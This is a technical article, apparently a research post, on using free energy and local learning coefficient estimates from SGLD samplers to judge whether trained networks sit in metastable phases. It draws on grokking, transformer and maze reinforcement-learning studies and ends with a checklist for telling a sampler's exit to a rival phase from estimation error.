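Suppose the seeds fall into two groups. Group A has a loss of 0.100 and an LLC of 50, and group B has a loss of 0.101 and an LLC of 40.

| Training examples | A | B | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
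| 10,000 | 1,000 + 461 = 1,461 | 1,010 + 368 = 1,378 | B, by 82 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 + 691 = 100,691 | 101,000 + 553 = 101,553 | A, by 862 |

With 10,000 examples, the networks in A are the candidates for metastability. With a million, the networks in B are.

At a million examples, an error of 0.001 in one of the losses changes the comparison by 1,000 units, which is enough to reverse the ranking. An error in the LLCs could reverse it only if the true gap between them were above 72 instead of 10. Errors in the loss can therefore outweigh the LLC term at large n. At 10,000 examples, the same error in the loss changes the comparison by only 10 units, and the ranking holds unless the true LLC gap is as small as about 1.

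If all the networks trained on the same fixed dataset, one can compute their losses on every example, without sampling error. If each batch contained new data, one has to estimate the losses from a held-out sample. If two networks' losses on a single example differ with a standard deviation of 0.3, it takes about nine million held-out examples to measure the average gap with a standard error of 0.0001. An error of that size still adds up to 100 units over a million training examples.

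Trained weights rarely sit at the lowest point of their phase, which also distorts the LLC because the estimator uses the loss at those weights as its reference. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) compares three reference losses on five networks. After one epoch (a single pass through the training data), the average estimate was −3,161 with the checkpoint's own loss as the reference, 235 with the lowest loss on the sampler's path, and about 4,320 with a reference from the end of training. An LLC can't be negative, so the −3,161 only shows that the sampler had found weights with lower loss than the checkpoint. After 100 epochs, the first two references still disagreed, with the checkpoint's own loss giving 373 and the lowest loss on the path giving 91.

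Much of this error cancels in the ranking. With β = 1/log n, the two terms add up to n times the average loss of the samples, whatever the reference is, so ranking the groups directly by that sum is safer. The cancellation works only if the sampler stays in the phase, and it doesn't help if the loss is measured on too few examples.

The ranking also leaves out the constant in the free energy formula. Under a Gaussian prior with standard deviation 1, if the squared weight lengths of two groups differ by 200, their constants differ by 100, which would be enough to reverse the result at 10,000 examples.

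### Grokking: the LLC peaks and then falls

The test is most likely to work on a small, fixed dataset that every group fits almost perfectly. With 2,000 examples, an error of 0.001 in the loss changes the estimated free energy by 2, while an LLC gap of 100 changes it by 760.

Grokking experiments meet these conditions. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 1,024 hidden units, each of which squares its input, on addition modulo 53, using 100 seeds. They estimated the LLC throughout training from the training data alone. Training accuracy reached its maximum almost immediately. The LLC, averaged over the seeds, rose to a peak and then declined as accuracy on held-out data climbed.

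Cullen and colleagues interpret this as a move from a memorizing phase with a higher LLC to a generalizing phase with a lower one. Since both phases fit the training data, the generalizing phase should have the lower free energy, and the networks near the peak look metastable in hindsight. But someone who had stopped all 100 runs at the peak would have had only one group of networks and no other group to compare it with. The evidence of metastability here came from varying the training length, because the seeds behaved much alike.

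They also estimated the Hessian trace, which is the sum of the loss's curvatures in all directions and a common measure of how sharp a minimum is. The trace followed the LLC closely until the end of grokking, when the LLC kept falling to a plateau but the trace began to rise. Cullen and colleagues suggest that weight decay was simplifying the network while sharpening the directions that still mattered. For example, the loss a·w² has curvature 2a but an LLC of 1/2 for any positive a, so increasing a raises the trace and leaves the LLC unchanged.

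With this late decline, two networks in the same phase can have different LLCs just because one trained for longer, and the shorter run would then wrongly look metastable. Comparing the groups makes sense only after their LLCs have stopped drifting.

The networks being compared should also have the same architecture. The final LLC in these experiments grew in proportion to the hidden width, although networks of every width generalized, so no particular LLC value indicates a general solution.

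The theory in the same paper supports the ranking less clearly than the measurements do. It gives a typical general solution an LLC of K(3p − 1)/2, where K is the hidden width and p the modulus, or about 80,900 for the network above. It gives the memorizing solution an LLC between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2, or about 2,800 to 27,100. Taken at face value, these formulas imply that the memorizing phase is simpler.

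However, the two formulas count different things. The memorizing formula holds the first layer fixed, so it leaves out all the ways that changing that layer could raise the loss. The formula for the general solution assumes that all 1,024 hidden units do distinct jobs, but Cullen and colleagues point out that a trained network may use fewer. If it used fewer than about 340, its LLC would drop below the upper memorizing figure. The evidence that grokking lowers the LLC therefore comes from the measured curve rather than the formulas.

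An early experiment on modular addition, from a 2023 hackathon, measured the memorizing phase separately by training some networks on a table of random answers, where there is no rule to find, and others on real modular addition. The estimated LLC grew roughly as the square of the modulus p for the memorizing networks and in proportion to p for those trained on real addition. The memorizing networks had the higher LLC at values of p where both were measured, and the gap should widen as p grows. This is a clever way to measure a competing solution that training on the real task would not preserve, although a network that memorized random answers may differ from one that memorized sums.

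The hackathon networks also show why the groups in step 2 should be based on behavior. At the largest prime, the networks had between four and seven separate circuits (internal mechanisms) for addition, yet their LLCs were within about 10% of each other, so sorting by LLC would have put them all in one group. In these networks, the LLC grew less than proportionally with network size, unlike in the later result, perhaps because the architectures differ.

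*Measuring Structure Development in Algorithmic Transformers* describes another case of a falling LLC, in a small transformer whose attention heads (the parts that move information between positions in the input) became more specialized.

### Transformers and agents: the LLC mostly rises

Larger networks on richer tasks don't always move to a phase with a lower LLC, so a high LLC alone isn't enough reason to suspect that a seed has reached a metastable solution. One also has to compare the losses.

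Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the LLC of two transformers. One is a language model with about 3 million weights, trained on ordinary text. The other has about 50,000 weights and learns linear regression from examples in its input. It is like the transformers of Carroll and colleagues, except that every sequence has a new task. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues smoothed each LLC curve and placed a boundary wherever it leveled off, which divided each run into five stages.

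The last column below gives the number of training sequences above which the network at the end of a stage has lower free energy than the network at the start. The calculation leaves out the constant in the free energy formula.

| Stage (steps) | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What the network learned | End ranks lower above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Language model** | | | | |
| 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Which token tends to follow which | 42 |
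| 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common short phrases | 81 |
| 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | First half of a mechanism for copying earlier text | any number |
| 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Second half of that mechanism | 99 |
| 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No clear change found | 14 |
| **Regression transformer** | | | | |
| 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | To predict about zero every time | 400 |
| 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | To use the examples in the input | 405 |
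| 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | To do better on typical inputs and worse on very large ones | any number |
| 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The same, as many weights went to zero | any number |
| 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | No clear change found | 825 |

The local learning coefficient (LLC) rose in seven of the ten stages and fell along with the loss in the other three. Hoogland and colleagues note that current theories of how networks develop don't account for the decreases in the LLC.

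For any realistic amount of data, the loss determines how these stages rank, though the crossings at a few dozen sequences shouldn't be taken literally. The LLC estimates could be too low, since most checkpoints are not at a minimum and the sampler needed a strong pull toward the checkpoint to give stable results. But even if the true LLC difference in the language model's fourth stage were 100 times larger, the crossing would come at only about 21,500 sequences.

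Step 5 of the test is too strong. A network in a lower-ranking group is not in the equilibrium phase, but the ranking doesn't measure how long the network would stay where it is. For example, a language model stopped at step 900 would count as metastable because the same model at step 6,500 has a much lower free energy, even though its loss was still falling at step 900 and it had not finished training.

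Runs with other seeds divided into similar stages. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes, such as the appearance of in-context learning, to show up as separate plateaus in the local learning coefficient. A network could therefore switch between two smaller mechanisms without visibly changing the curve.

The clearest example of an LLC that rises from phase to phase comes from reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error from rewards. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues trained a network with 15 convolutional layers to steer a mouse to a piece of cheese on a 13 × 13 grid. The cheese was often in the top-left corner. They used the regret in place of the loss. The regret is how far the average reward falls short of the best possible.

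Their sorting by behavior is a good model for step 2. They wrote down several strategies exactly, as the probability of each move in each of the 14,520 possible positions. They then assigned a checkpoint to a strategy if the distance between their move probabilities was below a cutoff of 15% of the largest possible distance. They report that changing the cutoff within a certain range made little difference.

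With one choice of settings and 25 seeds, the networks passed through three phases:

| Strategy | Mean LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Move up or left at random | 28 | 6 |
| Head for the corner, passing through the cheese where possible | 126 | 47 |
| Go straight to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

Each switch cut the regret sharply and raised the LLC. A network in the final phase therefore has the highest LLC, and it is the only one without a better phase to switch to. After the networks settled into this phase, their LLC drifted down while their behavior barely changed, as also happened after grokking.

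The standard deviations are large enough that the test needs many seeds. One group's standard deviation of 85 in the LLC corresponds to about 780 units of free energy at n = 10,000, so a ranking based on one network from each group could easily be wrong by hundreds of units. Averaging over 25 seeds reduces the standard error of that group's mean LLC to about 17, or 160 units.

Whether the LLC should go up or down depends on the losses, and the LLC alone can't rank two groups unless their losses differ by at most a small multiple of (log n)/n.

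### What it means when seeds disagree

Counting seeds could replace the estimates only if SGD drew networks from the posterior. The share of seeds in each group would then give the free energy gap directly, and a 60–40 split would mean a gap of log 1.5, or about 0.4.

There is some evidence that the solutions SGD finds loosely follow the Bayesian posterior. Mingard (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, estimated how often SGD arrives at a particular function that fits the training data, for a range of architectures and datasets. These frequencies correlated strongly with the functions' posterior probabilities, which Mingard estimated separately with Gaussian processes (a standard approximation for very wide networks). Smaller differences remained and depended on training settings.

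*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) says the claim that training samples from the posterior is likely false for real networks. SGLD samples from the posterior in principle, but only after an unrealistically long run. SGD would also need such a long run, and its distribution also differs from the posterior at small scales.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker tested the connection in *Almost Bayesian*. They trained many identical networks with SGD on a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, used SGLD to approximate the posterior, and grouped the solutions from both methods into clusters. The SGD solutions were more concentrated in one cluster than the posterior samples were. They then adjusted the SGD distribution for how easily SGD moves through each region, which depends on the LLC. The two distributions then almost matched, with a divergence of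 0.009.

This suggests that one can't infer posterior weights from seed counts without a correction, and the correction itself is uncertain. The correction includes a length scale that Hennick and De Baerdemacker chose by comparing their theory with the SGD results, so a close match is less surprising than it looks. Their theory also assumes that SGD has reached an approximately steady state, which is in doubt for a network that may be metastable.

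Still, a split between seeds is informative. In the worked example with 10,000 examples, B is ahead by 82 units, which gives posterior odds of about 10³⁵ to 1. If training drew from the posterior, essentially no seed would end up in A. So if 60 of 100 seeds do, SGD has not equilibrated between the two phases, and the networks in A are either stuck there or still leaving it. The posterior would split the seeds only if the gap between the phases were small. In this example, the gap is less than 5 units only when n is between about 111,000 and 122,000.

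This argument works only if the groups are separate phases and their free energies are estimated reliably. It also defines equilibrium by the posterior. If the engineer cares instead about SGD's own long-run distribution, a split shows only that the runs have not all converged to one phase. Some runs may be stuck, or SGD may visit both phases in the long run.

Comparing training lengths helps to distinguish stuck networks from slow ones. If the share of seeds in A drops from 60% at 100,000 steps to 20% at a million, networks are leaving A and the rest will probably follow. Carroll and colleagues' ridge-like networks would have shown this decline for pools of 16 to 128 tasks. If the share stays at 60%, A might be metastable with a very long lifetime, or SGD might be biased toward it.

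When all the seeds give similar local learning coefficients, we learn much less. The networks may be in the equilibrium phase, or they may all have reached a metastable one that is easier for SGD to find. Every run starts from random weights drawn from the same distribution, so the runs don't search the whole weight space independently.

A small number of seeds can also mislead. In 2026, a researcher trained 20 seeds of a toy autoencoder much like the one studied by Chen and colleagues, with the same settings each time. In the textbook account, the network stays on a plateau and then jumps to a solution that makes full use of its two dimensions. Only about a quarter of the seeds did this, and around one in five stayed in a worse solution. Someone who trained only one network would have had a good chance of mistaking an unusual result for the typical one.

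The same researcher tested whether changes in the LLC reveal when a network forms a new circuit. In runs with a clean jump, the LLC was higher at the jump than at randomly chosen points in the same run. But at a different sparsity (the share of inputs that are zero), where there was no jump, the LLC drifted about three times as far as it did at the standard setting. The researcher concluded that the LLC is useful for confirming a transition that other measurements also detect, but is too noisy to use alone. These were informal experiments on one tiny network, but the drift is consistent with the late declines after grokking and in the cheese task, where the LLC changed a good deal while the networks' behavior did not.

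### Rivals that no seed finds

A flat LLC curve doesn't guarantee equilibrium either. The LLC depends only on the loss landscape near the current solution, so another phase elsewhere doesn't affect it. For example, the toy autoencoder's 5-gon has the same LLC before and after the 6-gon becomes the equilibrium phase.

The cheese experiment shows the same thing in a trained network. In the phase where the mouse moved up or left at random, the LLC held steady at about 28 across all 25 seeds. Someone looking only at that part of the curve would have seen no sign that the networks would go through two further phases.

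Comparing seeds reveals only the phases that SGD reaches with the given settings. Elliott and colleagues repeated the cheese task with 12 combinations of settings and 14 or 15 seeds for each, varying how often the cheese was in the corner and how much the network discounted later rewards. In two combinations, no run entered the middle phase, and the networks went directly from random moves to the best strategy. In a third, some runs entered it and others skipped it. The middle strategy was still available to the network in all three cases, but comparing seeds in either of the first two would have missed it.

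In this case the missing phase was worse than the one the networks reached, so its absence did no harm. A missing phase with a lower free energy would be a problem, and no number of seeds can rule one out if SGD can't reach it from a random start.

One partial remedy is to look for competing solutions in other ways. An engineer can train networks with more data, stronger weight decay or a different learning rate, train them on a simpler version of the task, or construct a solution by hand. The engineer then needs to measure all the candidates with the same loss and data, because the free energy of a phase depends on both.

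Elliott and colleagues explain that they can train a network with one combination of settings and estimate its LLC with the loss from another. Changing the settings changes how much each strategy earns, but not which strategy is best or where the intermediate ones lie in weight space.

In most other tasks, a network trained on different data will not be at a minimum of the original loss. One can check this by briefly continuing its training on the original task. If its loss settles quickly and its behavior stays the same, it can be ranked as a competing phase. If it soon reverts to the behavior of the other seeds, it probably moved downhill in loss into their phase and was never in a separate phase on the original task.

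## What does it mean when the estimate changes with the localization strength?

Comparing seeds reveals only the phases that SGD reaches from random starting weights. The SGLD sampler behind the LLC estimate starts from the trained network, and a pull of strength γ toward the trained weights keeps it close. If a better phase lies nearby, lowering γ may let the sampler move into it. The average loss of the samples then drops, and the estimate shifts or even turns negative.

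The estimate changes with the localization strength γ even when no other phase is nearby. The change could still be an easily computed sign of metastability, but one first has to know how the estimate depends on γ within a single basin.

### A single basin

Suppose the loss rises as ½·a·x² along each direction around the minimum, where x is the displacement and a the curvature, which differs between directions. The loss and the spring both pull the sampler back, so x follows a Gaussian distribution with variance 1/(nβ·a + γ). The average excess loss in that direction is ½·a times this variance. Adding up the directions and multiplying by nβ, as the estimator does, gives

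λ̂ = ½ · Σ nβ·a_i / (nβ·a_i + γ)

A direction with nβ·a_i far above γ contributes ½ to the estimate, and one with nβ·a_i far below γ contributes almost nothing. The estimate is therefore roughly half the number of directions with curvature a_i above γ/(nβ). A smaller γ lowers this cutoff, so the estimate rises.

For example, suppose 1,000 directions have curvatures spread evenly on a log scale from 0.0001 to 100, and nβ = 30. The true LLC is 500.

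| γ | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 149 |
| 5 | 232 |
| 0.5 | 315 |
| 0.05 | 396 |
| 0.005 | 465 |
| 0 | 500 |

Over most of this range, the estimate is linear in log γ. Each tenfold drop in γ adds about 83 to it, which is half the number of directions in a tenfold range of curvature. The estimate levels off only when γ falls below nβ times the smallest curvature. It nearly triples as γ falls from 50 to 0.05, even though this basin has no other phase competing with it.

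In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen and colleagues found that the estimate depends strongly on the localization strength γ. When they changed only the sampler's settings for one trained network, the estimates varied by orders of magnitude. They describe the relationship between γ and the estimate as log-linear at each of several sampler step sizes.

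An uneven spread of curvatures can produce changes that large, but an even spread can't, except when γ is so large that the estimate approaches zero. If the number of directions triples with every tenfold drop in curvature, for example, the estimate also triples with every tenfold drop in γ, which gives a straight line on a log-log plot. A single basin can therefore account for the result.

The estimate rises when localization is weaker because the sampler moves far enough along slightly curved directions for their curvature to affect the loss. Cullen and colleagues attribute the rise to volume, which they say grows exponentially as the sampler becomes less localized. But in a perfectly flat direction, the sampler can have more room without any change in the loss or the estimate. Their advice to compare LLC estimates only when the sampler settings are identical still holds.

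The formula also gives a first test. In a quadratic basin with the spring centered on the minimum, loosening the spring can only raise the estimate, so a fall must have another cause.

### A better phase nearby

Suppose a second phase lies at distance d from the trained weights and has a loss lower by D. Its lower loss multiplies its weight in the sampled distribution by exp(nβ·D), and the stretched spring multiplies it by exp(−γ·d²/2). If we ignore the volumes of the two phases, the second outweighs the first when

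γ < 2·nβ·D / d²

With nβ = 30 and D = 0.02, the threshold is 0.048 when d = 5 and 0.0012 when d² = 1,000. Cullen and colleagues used γ = 5 for their main experiments, and *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) lists the same value for one of its experiments. At that value, the sampler would practically never visit either of these phases.

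The volumes can matter much more than the loss. In grokking, both solutions fit the training data, so D is close to zero, but the general solution has more flat directions. Each extra flat direction multiplies the general solution's weight by roughly √(nβ·a/γ), where a is the curvature of the corresponding direction in the memorizing solution. Suppose the LLC gap is 100, which corresponds to 200 extra flat directions, and a is about 1. With nβ = 30 and d² = 1,000, the general solution outweighs the memorizing one below γ ≈ 0.74. This threshold is about 600 times the one for a loss gap of 0.02 at the same distance.

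The sign would also be clear in this case, because the estimate would fall by nearly 100 once the sampler crossed. Cullen and colleagues varied γ on a fully trained network. Repeating the sweep on a checkpoint from the LLC peak, where the network still memorizes, would test the idea more directly.

When the rival differs mainly in loss, the change in the estimate is hard to detect. After the sampler has moved, the estimate is the rival's own estimate minus nβ·D. In the example with D = 0.02, this lowers the estimate by 0.6, too little to notice in an LLC of several hundred. The loss difference also favors the better phase only weakly, so even without a spring the sampler would spend only about 65% of its time there.

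A larger nβ strengthens the sign but makes the barrier harder to cross. The next table assumes D = 0.02, d = 5 and a loss barrier of height 0.02. The last column, exp(nβ × barrier height), is the factor by which the barrier lengthens the wait for a crossing.

| nβ | Threshold for γ | Shift in the estimate | Wait multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.048 | −0.6 | 1.8 |
| 300 | 0.48 | −6 | about 400 |
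| 1,000 | 1.6 | −20 | about 500 million |

A hot sampler crosses the barrier easily but its average loss hardly changes, while a cold sampler's average loss would drop clearly if it could cross. Intermediate temperatures look best, but the right one depends on the barrier, which is unknown beforehand.

The shift is also limited for a network that already fits its data. If the loss can't go below zero, D can't exceed the network's current loss. At nβ = 30, the shift can therefore lower the estimate for a network with a training loss of 0.016 by at most 0.5. Any larger drop must come from a difference in LLC or from an error.

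### The sampler ranks phases at its own temperature

An exit shows which phase the sampler favors at nβ, but we usually want to know which phase the posterior favors at n. These phases differ in the toy autoencoder of Chen and colleagues. With the tabulated losses and 1,000 examples, the posterior favors the 6-gon, while a sampler at β = 1/log n favors the 5-gon.

A 5-gon trained on 1,000 examples is then metastable, but its sampler would tend to stay near it however weak the localization, so the test would miss the metastability. A 6-gon is in equilibrium, but its sampler may well move to a 5-gon if the localization is weak and the run is long enough. The estimate would then rise from 8.5 to about 10, because the 5-gon has an LLC of 7 and its loss is higher by 0.0206, which adds about 3 at nβ ≈ 145. An engineer who took every shift as a sign of metastability would therefore misclassify the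 6-gon as metastable.

The engineer can solve this by using an exit only to find a candidate phase, then computing n × loss + LLC × log n for both phases, as with groups of seeds. Raising β toward 1 brings the sampler's ranking of the phases closer to the posterior's, but the sampler then takes longer to cross barriers.

In *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, Chen and Murfet describe a related limit on LLC estimates. They break the statistics of text into patterns, called modes, and order them by strength. For example, one mode from a large text collection links many two-token contexts to a closing bracket. They argue that LLC estimates hardly respond to modes below some strength, and that the inverse temperature controls this cutoff. If two phases differ only in whether the network has learned a rare pattern, estimates at a low inverse temperature may not distinguish them.

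### How far the chain can travel

A loose spring helps only if the chain of samples is long enough to reach the other phase. In a flat direction without a spring, the noise moves the weights a typical distance of √(ε·t) in t steps of size ε. Reaching a point at distance d therefore takes about d²/ε steps, even without a barrier.

Cullen and colleagues ran chains of 700 steps, including the discarded initial steps, with ε = 0.0001. If their sampler follows the update described earlier, reaching a rival at d = 5 would take about 250,000 steps, and reaching one at d² = 1,000 would take about 10 million. A downhill path would reduce these numbers, but a 700-step chain has practically no chance of reaching either rival.

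A short chain also hides the effect of the spring. After 700 steps at this step size, the variance in a flat direction is 0.07 without a spring and 0.059 with γ = 5. However small γ is, the chain behaves as if it had a spring of strength 1/(ε·t), about 14 here. If the engineer lowers γ far below this value, the estimate stops changing and looks as though it has converged.

The same γ can therefore have different effects in different set-ups. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* lists a step size of 0.003 and 500 steps, so 1/(ε·t) is about 0.7, and γ = 5 is strong enough to hold the sampler near its starting point. In the set-up of Cullen and colleagues, the chain ends before the localization has much effect on the flat directions.

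The sampler's total distance from the trained weights can also be misleading. With γ = 5 and 1,000 flat directions, a settled sampler is about 14 units away, since each direction adds about 1/5 to the squared distance. But it has typically moved only about 0.45 along any single direction, so it is still far from another phase that lies 5 units away in one particular direction.

Yingjia Cai's *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* probably contains an example of a false plateau. Cai describes the spring by a radius h (γ = 1/h²) and varied h on the two-weight loss u²·v², whose LLC is ½. The estimates below use the true minimum loss as the reference.

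| Radius h | γ | Mean estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 400 | 1.73 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.49 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 0.0004 | 0.39 |

The value at the top is high because the center of the spring lies slightly off the minimum, and a stiff spring keeps the samples up on the slope. From h = 1 onward, the estimate barely changes. But Cai also derived the exact value for a sampler that has settled completely, and that value keeps rising slowly, from 0.43 at h = 2 to 0.46 at h = 50.

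The length of the chain may explain the difference. With Cai's step size, the sampler moves a distance of about 1 in a flat direction over 100,000 steps, so a radius much larger than 1 can't affect the result. The gap at h = 50 is only about two standard errors, so it could also be due to chance. Cai warns against taking the plateau as proof that the result doesn't depend on the radius.

### Slopes and negative estimates

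All of this assumes that the trained weights are at a minimum. Often they aren't, and then the estimate can turn negative without any rival phase. Cai works out the simplest case, a loss that falls in a straight line with gradient g. The spring lets the sampler slide downhill until the two forces balance, and the estimate is

λ̂ = −(nβ)² · |g|² / γ

With nβ = 30, a gradient of length 0.075 is enough to lower the estimate by 1 when γ = 5, but a gradient of length 0.0075 is enough when γ = 0.05. Weaker localization therefore makes the estimate much more sensitive to a small remaining gradient.

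If the slope ends in a basin, the estimate can fall only so far as γ decreases. In the quadratic case, it approaches the basin's LLC minus nβ times the remaining drop in loss as γ goes to zero. Escape to a rival phase produces a shift of the same form, so the size of the shift can't distinguish an unfinished descent from an escape.

The effect can be large, as in Cai's image classifiers. After one epoch, the estimate was −3,161 with nβ = 10,000. The sampler had continued the training, so its samples had an average loss about 0.32 below the checkpoint's 0.79.

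At the usual settings, a rival phase is unlikely to cause a negative estimate in a finished network. The shift nβ·D would have to exceed the rival's estimate, so if the rival's LLC is 200 and nβ = 30, its loss would have to be more than 6.7 below the network's. It is more plausible that training had not actually finished. An error in the reference loss could also be the cause, since an error of 0.001 moves the estimate by 10 when nβ = 10,000.

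Despite these problems, researchers often get stable, positive estimates at weights that are not a true minimum. Chen and Murfet offer an explanation in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*. A small transformer may have no usable gradient toward the weakest patterns in its data. Its weights can then be close to a minimum of the loss on a dataset without those patterns, and the sampler moves nearly as it would on that dataset.

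They prove a version of this by bounding the distance between two chains that share the same random noise, one run on the real data and one on the simplified data. The bound is proportional to 1/(γ/(nβ) − M), where M limits how fast the gradient can change and is at least as large as the sharpest curvature. The bound requires γ > nβM.

The theorem requires a very stiff spring. By the single-basin formula, every direction then contributes less than ¼ instead of ½, so the estimate is less than half the true LLC. With nβ = 30 and γ = 5, no curvature could exceed 0.17, and trained networks usually have some directions much sharper than that. As the spring loosens toward the lowest stiffness the theorem allows, the bound grows to infinity. The theorem therefore does not cover the loose springs needed to search for exits, though the explanation may still hold there.

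### Profiles over several radii

Cai also measured how the estimate depends on the radius in five real networks, image classifiers trained on the MNIST handwritten digits. Cai set the radius to multiples of a base value that depends on the size of the checkpoint's weights. The estimator here was different, (nβ)² times the variance of the loss across the samples, which needs no reference loss.

| Radius multiplier | Relative γ | Epoch 1 | Epoch 40 | Epoch 100 |
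|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 1,170 | 65 | 70 |
| 1 | 1 | 1,385 | 180 | 228 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1,485 | 463 | 564 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 1,246 | 840 | 894 |

At epochs 40 and 100, the estimate rises about thirteenfold as the spring becomes 64 times weaker. The rise is smooth, as it would be in a single basin with many weakly curved directions, and the table shows no sign of the sampler leaving the basin. Cai kept the sampler's step size fixed, so part of the change could come from the step size rather than the landscape.

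The ranking of epochs by their estimates changes less with the radius than the estimates themselves do. The estimate fell between epochs 1 and 40 and rose by epoch 100 in 19 of the 20 combinations of network and radius. But when Cai removed the part of the loss variation that the local slope explains, the late rise disappeared in most cases. A pattern that holds at several radii can therefore still be caused by the local slope.

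The variance and ordinary estimates make a better test together than either does alone. In a quadratic basin, a direction that contributes ½·f to the ordinary estimate, where f is between 0 and 1, contributes ½·f² to the variance estimate, so the variance estimate is always smaller. If the sampler moves between two phases, the difference between their losses also adds to the variance estimate. When a chain splits its time evenly between phases whose values of nβ × loss differ by 40, that difference adds 400. A slope also raises the variance estimate, but it lowers the ordinary one.

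Cai's networks follow this pattern. At the base radius, the variance estimate was 180 against 253 at epoch 40 and 228 against 373 at epoch 100, as expected in a single basin. At epoch 1, when the loss was still falling steeply, it was 1,385 against −3,161.

The test needs accurate losses. Evaluating each sample on a random batch adds variance from the differences between batches. At epoch 40 and the base radius, this noise made up 77.5% of the raw value. Cai removed it by evaluating every sample on many independent batches and subtracting the variance that came from the batches.

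### What the sampler benchmark covers

In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five samplers on deep linear networks, where the true LLC is known. They generated weight settings with different LLCs within the same network to test whether each sampler could distinguish them. SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning, which sets each weight's step size according to the recent size of its gradients, performed best, probably because larger steps in flat directions let the chain settle there sooner, while small steps in sharp directions keep it stable.

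This benchmark tests accuracy within a phase. Hitchcock and Hoogland started the samplers at weights with the lowest possible loss, so no sampler could find a lower one. A sampler that scores well may still have trouble leaving a phase, or may leave too easily.

They also state the theory's assumption that the samples stay inside a walled neighborhood where no point has a lower loss than the trained weights and no equally good point has a lower LLC. The localizing spring has no wall, as Hitchcock and Hoogland acknowledge. If the samples can reach a better or simpler phase, the assumption fails and the estimate no longer measures the LLC of the trained network. Sweeping γ tests how loose the spring can be before this happens.

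Weak localization can also make the basic sampler unstable. If the gradient grows faster than linearly with distance, the sampler can overshoot, land where the gradient is larger, and overshoot again. Hitchcock and Hoogland cite a proof that this sampler, without random batches, diverges under that condition. Full divergence is obvious because the loss explodes, but a few brief excursions are harder to spot because they only raise the average loss, which makes it look as if the sampler has found another phase.

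### Calibration can remove the evidence

Researchers usually choose sampler settings by running trials and looking for stable ones. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* warns that with a small nβ the sampler may cross into another basin, and the estimate would then no longer be local. It recommends raising nβ before adding a spring, because the spring changes the distribution. It also suggests running several independent chains and checking whether their losses have leveled off. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* reports that the step size, γ and nβ have to be tuned together, which leaves few usable combinations. Its team chose them using separate diagnostics of whether the sampler was working properly, and did not systematically study how the results depend on them.

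A standard check in sampling is whether chains with different random noise level off at the same loss. Near the localization strength at which chains begin to escape the phase, some will have escaped and others won't, so they level off at different losses. A researcher who wants to measure one phase can sensibly strengthen the localization until the chains agree, but this discards the evidence of a second phase. An engineer testing for metastability should keep the rejected runs and examine the chains that disagree.

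### Telling an exit from an error

Most of the checks need only a few more runs of the sampler.

1. **Halve the step size and double the number of steps.** Large steps inflate the spread in sharp directions by a factor of 1/(1 − ε·(nβ·a + γ)/4). In Cai's test on a plain quadratic loss with a true value of ½, the estimate was 0.53 at one step size and 0.55 at twice that size. On u²·v², where the target was about 0.43, it ranged from 0.30 to 0.57 as the step size grew a thousandfold. A change that shrinks with the step size is an error. Larger batches are worth trying too, since batch noise heats the sampler.

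2. **Lengthen the chain at the same step size.** If the estimate keeps drifting, the chain hasn't settled. After an exit, the loss typically drops to a new level within a short stretch of steps and stays there, and different chains make the move at different times. A slope gives a similar decline in every chain from the first step.

3. **Check the balance of forces.** For a sampler that has settled, the average of nβ·(w − w*)·∇L(w) + γ·|w − w*|² equals the number of weights, where ∇L is the gradient of the loss. This follows from integration by parts and holds for any shape of loss. It also holds, very nearly, for a sampler that has settled in a different phase. A total that is too low points to a short chain, and one that is too high to large steps or batch noise. The two errors can cancel, so a correct total is only partial reassurance.

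4. **Multiply nβ and γ by the same factor.** In a quadratic basin the estimate depends only on their ratio and stays the same. A shift caused by lower loss grows in proportion to nβ. Very flat directions, where the loss rises as a fourth power or more, also break the rule, but their effect is mild.

5. **Restart from the end of the chain.** Take the last weights, remove the spring and the noise, and run gradient descent until the loss settles. Then do the same from the original weights, and compare the loss and behavior of the two results on inputs that separate the candidate solutions.

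The restart is the most informative check because it distinguishes a slope in the loss from a barrier. If the descents from the original and sampled weights end in the same place, with a lower loss than the original network, its training was unfinished. If both return to the original solution, the sampler never left that basin, and the shift in the estimate came from the basin itself or from an error. If they end in different phases, the sampler has found a phase that plain descent from the original weights doesn't reach. A new chain started at the new weights, with strong localization and the original settings, gives the LLC needed to rank the two phases.

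| Cause | Estimate as the spring loosens | Half the step size | nβ and γ both larger | Descent from the original weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single basin | Rises smoothly, then levels off | No change | Little change | Stays |
| Unfinished training | Falls, often below zero | No change | Falls further | Reaches a lower loss |
| Rival phase | Jumps in some chains, usually down | No change in the new level | Larger jump, but fewer crossings | Stays |
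| Steps too large | Too high or erratic | Error shrinks | Error grows | Stays |

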